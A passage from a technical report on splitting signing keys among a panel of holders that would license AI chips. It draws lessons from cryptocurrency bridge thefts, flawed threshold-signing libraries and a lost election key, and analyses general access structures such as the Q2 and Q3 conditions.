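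The chip's security depends on how it combines the designs. Valsorda warns that a system moving to new signatures is secure only once it stops accepting any of the vulnerable ones. A chip that accepted either an old or a new signature would be only as secure as the weaker of the two. Petrie's blocks avoid this because each guards a different function. If a quarter of the blocks used each design, someone who broke elliptic curves would unlock only a quarter of them, and the chip still wouldn't work.

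The same arrangement makes it easier to stop the chip by accident or obstruction. The holders must issue every kind of licence, so if they lose the key for one design, the blocks that depend on it shut down and the whole chip stops. The panel therefore needs five of its nine holders but all four of its designs.

Schneier was surprised that the NSA recommended post-quantum algorithms so strongly, since cryptographers have studied them for less time than older algorithms and AI might find more weaknesses in them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. HAWK and NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They use different lattice problems,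 but a broad advance in lattice mathematics could weaken both. NIST's hash-based standard, SLH-DSA, would be better to pair with ML-DSA because it doesn't use lattices.

Post-quantum signatures are also much longer. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve. At two billion licences a day, the rate Petrie's figures imply for a million chips, the daily volume of signatures would rise from about 130 gigabytes to almost five terabytes. Threshold versions of ML-DSA are newer and more cumbersome than those for elliptic curves, so the holders would have less experience to rely on.

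The symmetric and cryptography-free blocks avoid public-key mathematics but need secrets on the chip. Whoever programs those secrets at the factory sees them all and could keep a copy, as a dishonest dealer could with a split key. If each of a million chips had a thousand such blocks, the 10,000-bit secrets would fill about 1.25 terabytes, which would fit on one portable drive. The nine holders could split their copy by Shamir's method, but that would not protect against a second copy at the factory.

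The designs can also share smaller parts. Most of them need a random number generator for their nonces. Petrie suggests that some blocks instead use a counter, recorded by permanently changing tiny elements called antifuses. Writing to an antifuse takes a high voltage, which several blocks would probably get from a shared circuit. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might be able to disable such a voltage source. Blocks with different algorithms could then lose their protection against reused licences at the same time.

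## Holders that share software, procedures or staff

Key holders with different politics, hardware and suppliers can still run the same program, trust the same administrator or approve requests on the same web page. The best record of the consequences comes from digital finance, where companies split control of money among several keys and record payments on public ledgers called blockchains. After a theft, anyone can see when the money left, and the victims often publish an account of the cause.

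### Ronin's nine validators

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, players moved money in and out of Ronin through a bridge, a link to another blockchain. Nine validators, computers that each held a signing key, guarded the bridge. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine, the same rule as in the nine-holder example.

Sky Mavis ran four of Ronin's nine validators. The company's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, says attackers compromised one employee, used that access to get into the company's systems, and gained control of all four. They needed one more signature. The Axie DAO, a separate body, had let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf during a surge of users in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attackers could get the Axie DAO's signature from inside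 Sky Mavis.

On 23 March 2022 the attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars, worth $625 million according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, when a user complained of being unable to withdraw funds.

Checking who owned the validators would have revealed a bloc of four, one short of the threshold. The forgotten permission raised it to five, but discovering that would have required checking what each validator's settings allowed.

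Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. The attackers' five signatures would not have been enough to meet the new threshold, but any two slow validators could now accidentally stop withdrawals. The company also named the small number of validators as the root cause, and planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators would help only if Sky Mavis neither ran the new ones nor had permission to sign for them.

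### One account and one laptop

Multichain, another bridge, used threshold signing so that no single server held the key. In May 2023 Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports the company's explanation that the signing servers all ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account and that the usual signers had lost access to them. In July more than $130 million left the bridge without authorisation, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*.

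Only whoever controlled the account could sign, which excluded the team. The police had also confiscated Zhaojun's computers, phones and hardware wallets. A government that wanted this panel's key could gain access to all the servers through one arrest, without serving an order on each operator.

QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline*, which relies on public reporting, describes a similar case from June 2026. Humanity Protocol, a digital identity project, lost $36 million because one laptop held enough keys to satisfy both its 3-of-6 and 3-of-5 rules. Someone would have had to ask where each key was and who could log in to the laptop to discover this, since a list of six key holders would not have shown it.

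### Chainflip's 150 validators

Chainflip, a service for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, already had more validators than Ronin had hoped for. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that it split its keys among 150 validators and required 100 of them for any signature. If each validator had an independent 5% chance of being corrupted, the chance of at least 100 being corrupted would be about one in 10⁹¹.

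On 21 November 2026 an attacker took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in two of Chainflip's vaults, using valid signatures that the network had never requested. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to a flaw in a third-party networking library that the validator software used. The attacker registered one new validator account, which was never admitted to the signing group, but existing validators accepted connections from it. The attacker apparently used those connections to run code on their machines and copy the key shares. Chainflip is still investigating and has not confirmed every step.

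The Chainflip thief took the first bitcoin less than twenty hours after registering, a shorter time than the three days between Chainflip's key replacements. Those replacements should have hindered a thief who collected shares one at a time.

An automated monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft. It had raised false alarms before, so Chainflip had not yet connected it to the system that alerts staff, and nobody raised the alarm for another 52 minutes. New keys were active by 08:22 that morning, but the old key still controlled the money left in the old Bitcoin vault. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* reports that the attacker used it to take another 10.48 bitcoin three hours later. AI chips with a public key wired into their circuits would permanently accept signatures made with the matching private key, even after it was stolen.

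### Flaws in shared libraries

Threshold signing is hard to program, so many projects copy or adapt an existing library, and a mistake can spread from one project to others this way. *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes two flaws found in 2021 that affected a library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and code in five other projects.

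One flaw involved Shamir's method, in which no holder may receive the point at x = 0, because its height is the secret. The affected programs gave each participant the point at its own ID number and rejected an ID of 0, but they accepted other IDs that leave a remainder of 0. In the earlier example, where all arithmetic is modulo 13, a participant with ID 13 would receive f(13) = 7 + 4 × 13 = 59, which leaves a remainder of 7, the secret. The other flaw allowed a participant to crash other participants' machines. A single dishonest holder could therefore steal secrets or stop the signing, whatever the threshold.

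Trail of Bits told Binance within two days of finding the first flaw, but took until early December to identify the other affected projects and warn them. Five of the six had fixed their code by 20 December. The delay matters because one project's published fix can show an attacker what to look for in the others.

A second disclosure, Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes*, concerns keys that holders generate jointly, without a dealer. Each holder draws a random polynomial, and the key comes from their sum. On a 5-of-9 panel, each polynomial should have degree four, so that five shares determine the sum. If one holder uses a polynomial of degree nine, the sum also has degree nine and takes ten shares to determine. The panel has only nine, so it can never sign. The other holders can prevent this by counting the values that each holder publishes about its polynomial,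 but ten implementations lacked this check.

Copying cannot easily explain all ten, because the code came from many teams and implemented several protocols. The pattern looks more like the result of Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which programmers who worked separately made the same mistakes. A likely reason, which Trail of Bits had suggested in 2021, is that programmers had almost no guidance beyond academic papers on implementing these methods safely.

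The investigation that led to the second disclosure began when Trail of Bits reviewed Chainflip's code and found it already had the necessary check. Chainflip had been more careful about cryptography than most, but it later lost its shares through a networking library. A designer who audits only a panel's signing code would miss such a flaw.

THORChain, a service similar to Chainflip, had copied Binance's library and fixed the 2021 flaw promptly. On 15 May 2026 it lost about $10 million through three other weaknesses in the same library, according to THORChain's report on the theft. Binance had fixed two of them in August 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain kept using its older copy because each weakness seemed minor on its own, but one malicious validator combined them to recover a vault's entire key. A proof that a scheme tolerates t corrupted holders applies only to software that does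 what the proof describes, and THORChain's software could not tolerate even one.

The theft did not affect funds that THORChain protected with a different signature scheme. THORChain is considering requiring two signatures from different schemes for each vault, so that an attacker would have to break both. It also plans to watch for validators that cause an unusual number of failed signings.

### Approvers who see the same screen

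Thieves took $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, on 21 February 2025 without obtaining any of its keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* notes that major news outlets called it the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then. The money was in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction, and they all did so through a web page run by the wallet's supplier, Safe.

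Investigators found that attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The attackers altered the page two days before the theft, and Digital Money Box's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that the altered code was found on all three signers' computers. The page showed the signers a routine transfer, but what they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) adds that "blind signing" was part of the problem, meaning that the signers had no readable version of the transaction to compare with the page.

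According to DL News, the investigators had found no intrusion into Bybit's own systems by the time they reported. An inspector who visited each signer before 19 February would probably have found nothing wrong. The altered code acted only on transactions from Bybit and one other address, so Safe's other customers saw a page that worked normally.

An attacker can also deceive approvers in person. On 1 April 2026 Drift Protocol, a trading platform, lost about $285 million in twelve minutes. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* describes how the attackers posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then obtained what amounted to a pre-signed blank cheque from the platform's Security Council, whose members held administrative powers. The members may have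 been honest but trusted the same visitors.

In five of these systems, the number of separate failures was far smaller than the nominal rule suggests.

| System | Nominal rule | Loss | Failures that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | $625 million | 2: an intrusion into one company and a permission nobody revoked |
| Multichain, 2023 | Joint signing by several servers | More than $130 million | 1: control of one cloud account |
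| Bybit, 2025 | Approval by several signers | $1.46 billion | 2: an altered web page and blind signing |
| Humanity Protocol, 2026 | 3 of 6 and 3 of 5 | $36 million | 1: access to one laptop |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 | $12.6 million | 1: a flaw in one library |

These counts involve some judgement. Blind signing was Bybit's normal practice rather than a failure that day, so one could also say that Bybit was always one failure away from a breach.

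### The lost key in a cryptographers' election

A scheme that requires every key holder to take part is very hard to abuse, but it can fail because one person loses a key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic body for cryptographers, held an online election with encrypted votes. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the statement in which the association calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and says nobody can recover the result. The association had to hold the election again.

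The association had chosen the 3-of-3 rule so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* comments that collusion must have seemed a much greater risk to these experts than locking themselves out. According to Turner, a journalist at the news site Digit, the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures for trustees for the new election, and replaced Yung, who had resigned.

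The change made a lost key less serious and collusion easier. Suppose that each trustee, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a separate 5% chance of losing a key.

| Rule | Chance that corrupt trustees can decrypt votes | Chance that lost keys block the count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |

The new rule makes a blocked count about twenty times less likely and abuse 58 times more likely. The change can still be worthwhile if trustees are much more likely to lose a key than to be corrupt. But the written procedures could themselves become a common cause of key loss. If they contained a bad backup instruction, two careful trustees could both lose their keys by following it.

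The harm each failure does also matters. A lost key forced the association to hold a second election, but if corrupt trustees read secret votes, a second election could not undo the harm. In Petrie's design for AI chips, both failures could be permanent. A 9-of-9 panel of governments would be very hard to corrupt, but it would be unable to act if any one of the nine ministries lost its key, as one of three leading cryptographers did in the association's election.

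### Requests, devices and checks on a panel of states

In Petrie's main design, a holder signs a licence for a nonce. The nonce is a random number, so a holder who read it on an HSM's screen would know no more about the request than Bybit's signers knew about theirs. To decide whether to sign, the holder needs a record that links the nonce to a particular chip, its owner and its location. If one secretariat keeps that record for all nine holders, anyone who alters it can get nine honest holders to sign for a smuggled chip.

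Whoever builds the requests also has a great deal of power if the holders' software approves them automatically. On 29 October 2026, North Korean attackers took $6.3 billion from Binance. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that they stole no keys but wrote transactions that Binance's own systems then signed. Binance traced the theft to a months-long intrusion that reached its wallet engineers' devices (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). These wallets may not have had a k-of-n rule, but the theft shows the risk of software that signs any correctly formatted request.

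A licensing panel would depend on similar software, because it would have too many licences for officials to review each one. Binance's exposed wallets also paid out without human approval, because customers wanted their money quickly. Nine holders could reduce the danger if each wrote its own limits into its own software, such as a list of chips it has verified or a maximum number of licences a day. If all nine installed the same approval program, one flaw could defeat the limits at every holder.

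A few holders who check requests by separate means may not be enough. On a 5-of-9 panel, four holders could detect a forged request and refuse it, and the other five could still sign. If only four holders rely on the shared record, a forgery passes only if at least one of the five who check for themselves also misses it. Suppose each of those five independently detects a forgery 80% of the time. At least one will miss it 67% of the time, so the forgery will pass that often. If all nine check separately with the same success rate, at least five must miss it, which happens only 2% of the time.

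A holder who finds a forgery would help much more if they could pause signing while the others check again. This power would give each holder a temporary veto, which an obstructive government could misuse, so the pause would have to be short compared with the life of a licence.

The panel also needs to know who operates each holder's equipment. A small state might hire a contractor to run its HSM, and several states might hire the same one. A small state might also let an ally sign for it during a busy period, as the Axie DAO let Sky Mavis do. Continuous licensing would constantly pressure states to make such arrangements. An expiry date on every delegated permission would have stopped the Ronin attackers at four signatures, unless they found another way to get a fifth. To find the remaining links, an inspector would have to list every account that can log in to a holder's device, update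 its software or send it instructions.

### Financial thefts as evidence about states

North Korean government hackers were behind the thefts from Ronin, Bybit and Binance, and they were willing to spend months preparing. A panel of states would face the same kind of attacker, because a government that wanted unlimited licences for its AI chips could make at least as much effort.

The holders are less alike, because Chainflip and THORChain let anyone who put up enough money apply to become a validator, while a panel of states would choose its members by name. Governments can vet staff, guard rooms and keep devices offline in ways that a games company can't. They would lose some of this advantage if the panel had to sign licences all day, because its devices would need a constant connection to whatever delivers the requests. States also have alliances and secret legal powers that could connect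 holders in ways these companies never faced.

The cases show that certain links, such as a shared login or web page, can defeat a threshold of any size. They cannot show how often joint control fails, because systems that have worked for years rarely produce a post-mortem. The explanations also call for some caution, since the victims wrote many of them. Ronin blamed its small number of validators, which was less embarrassing than a permission it had forgotten to remove, and THORChain emphasised its attacker's sophistication.

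Governments may appear to have a better record partly because their failures are harder to see. Sky Mavis took six days to notice that $625 million was missing, even though stolen money shows up as a lower account balance. A forged licence takes nothing from anyone, and the chip runs just as it would with a genuine one. A government that discovered someone had copied its share might also prefer not to tell the other eight.

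## Rules that name which holders can fail together

A threshold rule counts signatures without regard to who gave them, so a 5-of-9 rule accepts five from one alliance just as it accepts five from governments that distrust each other. A designer who knows which holders are allied can instead write a rule such as "any two of the three alliances" and split the key so that only groups that satisfy it can sign.

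Mitsuru Ito, Akira Saito and Takao Nishizeki showed in 1987 how to share a secret under any rule of this kind, as long as adding a holder to a group that can use the key never makes the group unable to use it. Cryptographers call the collection of groups that can use the key its access structure, or access rule. Shamir's method is the special case in which only the size of the group matters.

In 1997, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer described an adversary structure, which lists every coalition that a system has to withstand. Any smaller part of a listed coalition also counts as listed, since if five holders can fail together, so can any four of them. Cachin and Tackmann point out in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) that Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter, who worked on computers that keep copies of the same data, independently introduced the same idea under the name "fail-prone sets".

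### When a working rule exists

A signing panel needs a rule that meets two requirements:

- No listed coalition can sign without help from someone outside it.
- If any listed coalition refuses to sign, the remaining holders can still do so.

Such a rule exists exactly when the Q2 condition holds, meaning that no two listed coalitions together include every holder.

Suppose first that two listed coalitions, A and B, together include every holder. If A refuses to sign, the remaining holders are all members of B. Under the second requirement they must be able to sign, but under the first they must not, so no rule can meet both requirements.

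Now suppose that no two listed coalitions together include everyone, and that any group may sign unless all its members belong to a single listed coalition. This rule meets the first requirement because no listed coalition can sign alone. It also meets the second. If coalition A refuses, the remaining holders can still sign, because if they all belonged to one listed coalition B, A and B together would include everyone, contrary to the assumption.

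For a plain threshold, the list contains every group of t holders, and the Q2 condition becomes 2t < n. With nine holders, t can be at most four, and a 5-of-9 scheme reaches that limit.

A panel divided entirely between two rivals cannot meet the condition. If American allies hold fifty seats and Chinese allies hold the other fifty, no rule can withstand both blocs, and adding seats for either side does not help. The panel needs at least one holder who belongs to neither bloc.

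The rule in the proof is the most permissive one that works. The strictest lets a group sign only if it includes everyone outside some listed coalition. For example, if the list contains every group of three on a panel of nine, the permissive rule is 4 of 9 and the strictest is 6 of 9, and 5 of 9 also works. The choice depends on whether the designer worries more about unlisted coalitions misusing the key or refusing to sign.

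A designer can also keep one list of coalitions that might misuse the key and another of coalitions that might refuse to use it. The same proof then shows that a rule exists when no coalition from the first list and one from the second together include every key holder. Separate lists help when, for example, a bloc might block licences for a rival's chips but would never forge one.

### Nine seats divided three ways

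The condition is easy to test on the panel of nine. Suppose the list contains each bloc as a whole.

| Sizes of the blocs | Do any two blocs fill the panel? | Plain thresholds that withstand every bloc | Does any rule work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 3 | No | 4, 5 or 6 of 9 | Yes |
| 5, 2 and 2 | No | None | Yes, "two of three blocs" |
| 5 and 4 | Yes | None | No |

When nine holders form three equal blocs, a plain threshold is enough. A threshold of five withstands the corruption of any one bloc plus one more holder, because the four corrupted holders can't sign and the remaining five can.

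When one bloc has five seats, a plain threshold has to be at least six to stop that bloc from signing alone. But the other four holders can sign without the bloc only if the threshold is four or lower. A "two of three blocs" rule meets both requirements because it counts the bloc of five once instead of five times. The large bloc needs one of the small blocs to sign with it, and the two small blocs can sign without it.

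If the nine key holders form blocs of five and four, the designer can't prevent both misuse and vetoes by a single bloc. A 5-of-9 threshold lets the larger bloc use the key alone. Requiring both blocs to sign prevents this but lets either bloc veto any licence.

Alpos (2023), in *Distributed Protocols with Threshold and General Trust Assumptions*, tests a rule that seems to escape this result. Nine parties belong to two organisations, one of five and one of four. Any five parties can act, and so can any four if two come from each organisation. But the rule assumes that no more than four parties can fail together, which excludes the failure of the entire larger organisation. If all five of its members did fail together, they could use the key alone.

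Adding one neutral holder to the blocs of five and four makes a rule possible, since the neutral can be the third party in a "two of three" rule. That holder then decides every dispute, and whoever corrupts it can hand the key to either bloc. To withstand a bloc plus any one other holder, the panel needs three neutrals, or twelve seats in all. With only two neutrals, the listed coalitions would include the bloc of five with one neutral and the bloc of four with the other, and those two coalitions together would include everyone.

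### Splitting the key twice

A "two of three blocs" rule doesn't specify which holders can sign for a bloc. If the list of groups that can fail together contains only the three blocs, the most permissive rule lets any two holders from different blocs sign, because no single bloc contains them both. An attacker could then get the key by bribing two people. The designer therefore has to plan for individual holders being corrupted as well as whole blocs, and can do so by giving each bloc an internal threshold.

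Two-level sharing does this. The dealer splits the key among the blocs, then splits each bloc's share among its members. The example at the start of this report, with a secret of 7 and arithmetic modulo 13, gave three shares of 11, 2 and 6, any two of which recover the secret. Here, these are the shares of the three blocs.

- The bloc of five has the share 11. The dealer hides it in the curve 11 + 3x + x² and gives the five members its heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 2, 8, 3, 0 and 12. Any three members can recover 11.
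- The first pair has the share 2. The dealer uses the line 2 + 5x and gives the members 7 and 12.
- The second pair has the share 6. The dealer uses the line 6 + 9x and gives the members 2 and 11.

Suppose the bloc of five refuses to take part. The first pair can recover its bloc's share as 2 × 7 − 12 = 2, and the second pair can recover its bloc's share as 2 × 2 − 11 = −7, which is 6 modulo 13. The two pairs can then combine 2 and 6 to recover the secret as 3 × 2 − 2 × 6 = −6, which is 7 modulo 13.

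The four holders don't need to recover the blocs' shares first. Combining the steps gives 6 × 7 − 3 × 12 − 4 × 2 + 2 × 11 = 20, which is again 7 modulo 13. Each holder only has to multiply its own number by a publicly known one, and somebody adds the results. Many threshold signature methods rely on the same kind of sum, so holders can use a two-level rule to sign without assembling the key.

To compare this with a plain threshold, suppose each bloc has its own common cause, independent of the others, with a 2% chance of corrupting all its members. Each holder's total risk is 5%, as before. The last column applies the same figures to refusals. In the bloc of five, it takes three members to act for the bloc.

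| Rule | Chance of misuse | Chance that refusals block signing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Two of three blocs, both members of a pair must agree | 0.13% | 0.92% |
| Two of three blocs, either member of a pair is enough | 0.92% | 0.13% |

With the same nine holders, both versions of the new rule do better than the plain threshold on both counts, entirely because the bloc of five can no longer sign or block alone. The small blocs are now the weak point. If both members of a pair must agree, one refusal in each pair stops all signing. If either member is enough, an attacker needs only one from each pair.

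### Holders who belong to two blocs at once

A holder can share political ties with some holders and equipment with others. Suppose nine holders come from three alliances and use HSMs from three makers, with one holder for each combination.

| | Maker X | Maker Y | Maker Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alliance | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second alliance | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Third alliance | 7 | 8 | 9 |

If the first alliance turns dishonest in the same year that maker X's HSMs turn out to be flawed, the attacker controls holders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. No plain threshold on nine holders can withstand every coalition of five. But if the list contains only coalitions made up of one alliance and one maker's customers, any two of them together leave out at least one holder, so the Q2 condition holds and there is a rule that withstands every coalition on the list.

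One such rule lets four holders sign if they form a square in the table, such as 5, 6, 8 and 9. The four honest holders form a square, and the five corrupted ones don't contain one. Cramer, Damgård and Maurer (1997) remark in *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* that the Q2 condition allows a system to survive some dishonest majorities, provided that it doesn't have to survive all of them.

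The drawback of the square rule is that the right three holders can stop all signing. Holders 1, 5 and 9 have no alliance or maker in common, but every square contains at least one of them. Under a 5-of-9 rule, blocking takes five refusals. The square rule makes sense only if the designer is much more worried about alliances and makers than about three unconnected holders happening to refuse at once.

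### Keeping a shared record

The Q2 condition is enough for signing a licence. A panel may also have to maintain a shared record, for example of which chips exist, who owns them and which licences it has issued. If the holders keep this record jointly over an ordinary network, they need the stricter Q3 condition, under which no *three* listed coalitions together include everyone.

The rule must account for a third coalition because a holder can't tell a silent colleague from one whose messages are late. The panel must therefore be able to settle one update without hearing from coalition A, and another without hearing from coalition B. Only holders outside both A and B are sure to have seen both updates. If all of them belong to a corrupted coalition C, they can confirm two contradictory versions of the record. To prevent this, at least one holder must be outside all three coalitions.

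The panel with three blocs of three fails this test. A corrupted bloc could tell one honest bloc that a chip belongs to a hospital and the other that smugglers have it, and each version would appear to have six supporters. Dividing the panel into blocs of three, two, two and two would satisfy the condition. For plain thresholds, Q3 means 3t < n, so nine holders can withstand only two corrupted ones when they keep a record, but four when they sign.

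Alpos gives an example with sixteen servers, one for each combination of four locations and four operating systems. The system can tolerate losing every server in one location and every server running one operating system at the same time, which is seven servers. A threshold would tolerate the loss of any five. The condition requires that no three tolerated failures together cover every server. It just holds here, because three failures that each remove one location and one operating system leave at least one server.

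How many coalitions matter depends on the task and the assumptions. Hirt and Maurer studied holders who jointly compute a result and want security that doesn't rest on an unsolved mathematical problem. They found that Q2 is necessary and sufficient if corrupted holders only pool what they know, and Q3 if they also send false messages. Cramer and colleagues showed that Q2 is enough even against false messages if the holders accept a standard assumption, such as that RSA is hard to break, and messages arrive on time. A licensing panel already relies on such an assumption for its signatures, so it could avoid Q3 for some tasks if it could guarantee prompt delivery.

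Real panels will also have honest holders with bad connections. Plain thresholds account for them with a simple sum. In one standard setting, three times the number of corrupted holders plus twice the number who lose messages must be less than n. Nine holders can therefore tolerate two who are corrupted and one who loses messages, since 6 + 2 = 8. In *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation*, Brazitikos and Zikas analyze the case where the designer lists specific combinations instead. The exact condition for joint computation is surprisingly complicated, and familiar techniques from the threshold case stop working. A designer who adds power cuts and network failures to the list can't assume that the two- and three-coalition tests still give the right answer.

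### Rivals who disagree about the blocs

So far the panel has had one list that everybody accepts, but rival governments may not agree on one. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 belong to one alliance, 4, 5 and 6 belong to its rival, and 7, 8 and 9 call themselves neutral. The first alliance suspects that holder 7 secretly sides with the rival, so it fears the coalition of 4, 5, 6 and 7. The rival suspects that holder 8 secretly sides with the first alliance, so it fears the coalition of 1, 2, 3 and 8.

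A signing key has only one rule, so the designer has to combine the two lists. This works here because the two feared coalitions together leave out holder 9, whom neither side suspects. If the rival alliance also suspected holder 9, the feared coalitions would together include all nine holders, and no rule could satisfy both sides. That would be true even if every neutral were honest, because the rule has to withstand the coalitions the rivals fear.

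Parties that keep a shared record can also use asymmetric trust, which Ivan Damgård and others introduced in 2007. Each party uses its own list of the coalitions it fears to decide when enough others have confirmed an update. Cachin and Tackmann proved that this can work when the B3 condition holds. B3 requires that, for any two parties, any coalition the first fears, any coalition the second fears and any group both fear together leave out at least one holder. If everyone has the same list, B3 becomes Q3.

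B3 can hold even when a single list combining everyone's fears would fail Q3. Suppose the first alliance also fears, as a separate possibility, that holder 9 alone might be corrupt. The combined list then has three coalitions, {4, 5, 6, 7}, {1, 2, 3, 8} and {9}, which together include the whole panel, so Q3 fails. But if holder 8 adopts the first alliance's list and holders 7 and 9 adopt the rival's, nobody on the rival's side fears holder 9. The two sides then fear no group in common, and B3 holds.

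Each party's protection depends on whether its list is right. Cachin and Tackmann call an honest party "wise" if its list includes the coalition that actually fails and "naïve" if it does not. A naïve party can also mislead a wise one. In their example, two of five parties are corrupt. A naïve party that expected at most one corrupt party records an update with the help of both corrupt parties. A wise party, whose list allowed for those two failing together, then asks them for the latest version and gets an old one.

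Two payment networks, Ripple and Stellar, already let participants choose whom to trust. Ripple's history suggests that these choices must largely agree. Early work on its protocol estimated that any two participants' lists of trusted participants had to overlap by at least 20%. According to Cachin and Tackmann, later analyses raised this to more than 40% and then to 90%, and one found that the network could get stuck unless practically everyone had the same list. Ripple also publishes a recommended list, which makes agreement easier but gives whoever writes it considerable influence.

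More recent theory is discouraging for rivals who hope to avoid negotiating a common list. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025), in *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust*, found that earlier protocols worked only if a group of wise parties could rely entirely on one another. Whenever such a group exists, the parties could have replaced their separate lists with a common one without leaving anyone worse off. The paper proposes protocols that need less shared belief. Such protocols are difficult to design because a method that works for a common list may fail when each party substitutes its own. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) showed this for a standard three-round procedure for collecting everyone's proposals.

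Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry all the way down*, then proved a much more general result for demanding tasks such as consensus, in which all the parties must settle on the same decision. Whenever parties with separate lists could still complete such a task, a suitable common list would also have let them complete it. With separate lists, parties can withstand some additional failures, but they can then complete only simpler tasks. One is consistent broadcast, which ensures that no two parties accept different versions of a message, although some may receive no message.

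In the panel of rivals, the first alliance is prepared to carry on if holder 9 fails, but only with everyone else's help. The rival alliance made no such plan and keeps waiting for holder 9, so neither side alone can settle a new entry in the record. A common list containing only {4, 5, 6, 7} and {1, 2, 3, 8} would keep the record going if either of those coalitions failed, but the first alliance would have to give up its protection against holder 9's failure.

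The procedure in the 2026 proof builds a common list by starting with a group whose confirmation would satisfy one party, then replacing each member with a group that would satisfy that member. Determining whether enough holders have confirmed an update takes at most 2n checks against the original lists, or eighteen for a panel of nine, so computing power is no obstacle. But every party must know every other party's list. Amores-Sesar and colleagues note that dishonest parties could lie about their lists or send different versions to different people, but leave that case open.

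Naming which holders can fail together may be the hardest part for governments. The first alliance would have to tell holder 7, in front of the whole panel, that it expects 7 to side with the enemy. It might prefer to submit a list that offends no one, and the rule would then protect against coalitions nobody really fears.

### Software for general rules

Cryptographers knew how to build these schemes for decades before anyone tested whether they were practical. Alpos and his doctoral supervisor, Christian Cachin, did so in *Do Not Trust in Numbers*, first released as a preprint (Alpos and Cachin, 2022). The thesis that contains the work describes it as the first implementation and practical assessment of cryptography with general trust.

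In this software, an administrator writes the rule as nested thresholds in a short text file. The program turns it into a monotone span program, a table of numbers in which each row belongs to a holder. A group can use the key if it can multiply its rows by suitable numbers and add the results to get a row with a 1 followed by zeros. The multipliers are public, like the 6, −3, −4 and 2 in the earlier example. For the panel with blocs of five, two and two, the table has six columns and nine rows, one for each holder. Each holder therefore stores one number, as in Shamir's method.

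Alpos measured the speed of joint signatures under a plain threshold, the rule for two organisations and a more complicated grid. A holder took the same time to make its part of a signature under all three. Combining the parts took longer under the complicated rules, but was still much quicker than checking each part separately. Alpos concludes that practical rules do not significantly reduce efficiency. These tests measured computing time but not network delays. In a separate test of a consensus protocol with up to 40 computers, a general rule written as a formula performed about as well as a threshold.

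As with a plain threshold, the chip receives only an ordinary signature, so the manufacturer doesn't have to build the rule into the silicon.

A panel of states could not use this software yet, for two reasons. It relies on a trusted dealer to create the key, and the thesis leaves a version without one to future work. It also produces BLS signatures, which use pairing-based cryptography, one of the kinds on the NSA's December 2026 list. Even if it were not on that list, Petrie's chips would need a different circuit to check BLS signatures. General rules also work mathematically with other signature methods, but someone would have to build and test those versions.

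### What a list costs

A list of coalitions can become very long. A panel of nine has 126 coalitions of four, while a panel of 21 has 352,716 coalitions of ten. The rule is usually much shorter when written as nested thresholds. One of Alpos's rules for sixteen servers allows 792 minimal groups to act, yet it takes only five thresholds to describe. But mathematicians have proved that for some rules the span program must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of holders. This is unlikely to be a problem for a panel of nine or even twenty, where there are few blocs and the designer has to be able to explain the rule to diplomats.

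A wrong list is a more serious danger. The proof doesn't cover coalitions that the designer left out, and a rule that fits the list closely may be weaker against them than a plain threshold. One example is the panel with blocs of five, two and two, under the rule that requires both members of a pair to agree. If the two pairs secretly depend on the same contractor, and there is a 2% chance that someone corrupts all four holders through it, the chance of misuse rises from 0.13% to more than 2%. Those four could not have signed on their own under 5 of 9. The rule stops the known bloc of five by relying on the small blocs being separate, so it needs better evidence that they are than a plain threshold would. The record of the Five Eyes and Crypto AG suggests that some of the most important ties may stay secret for decades.

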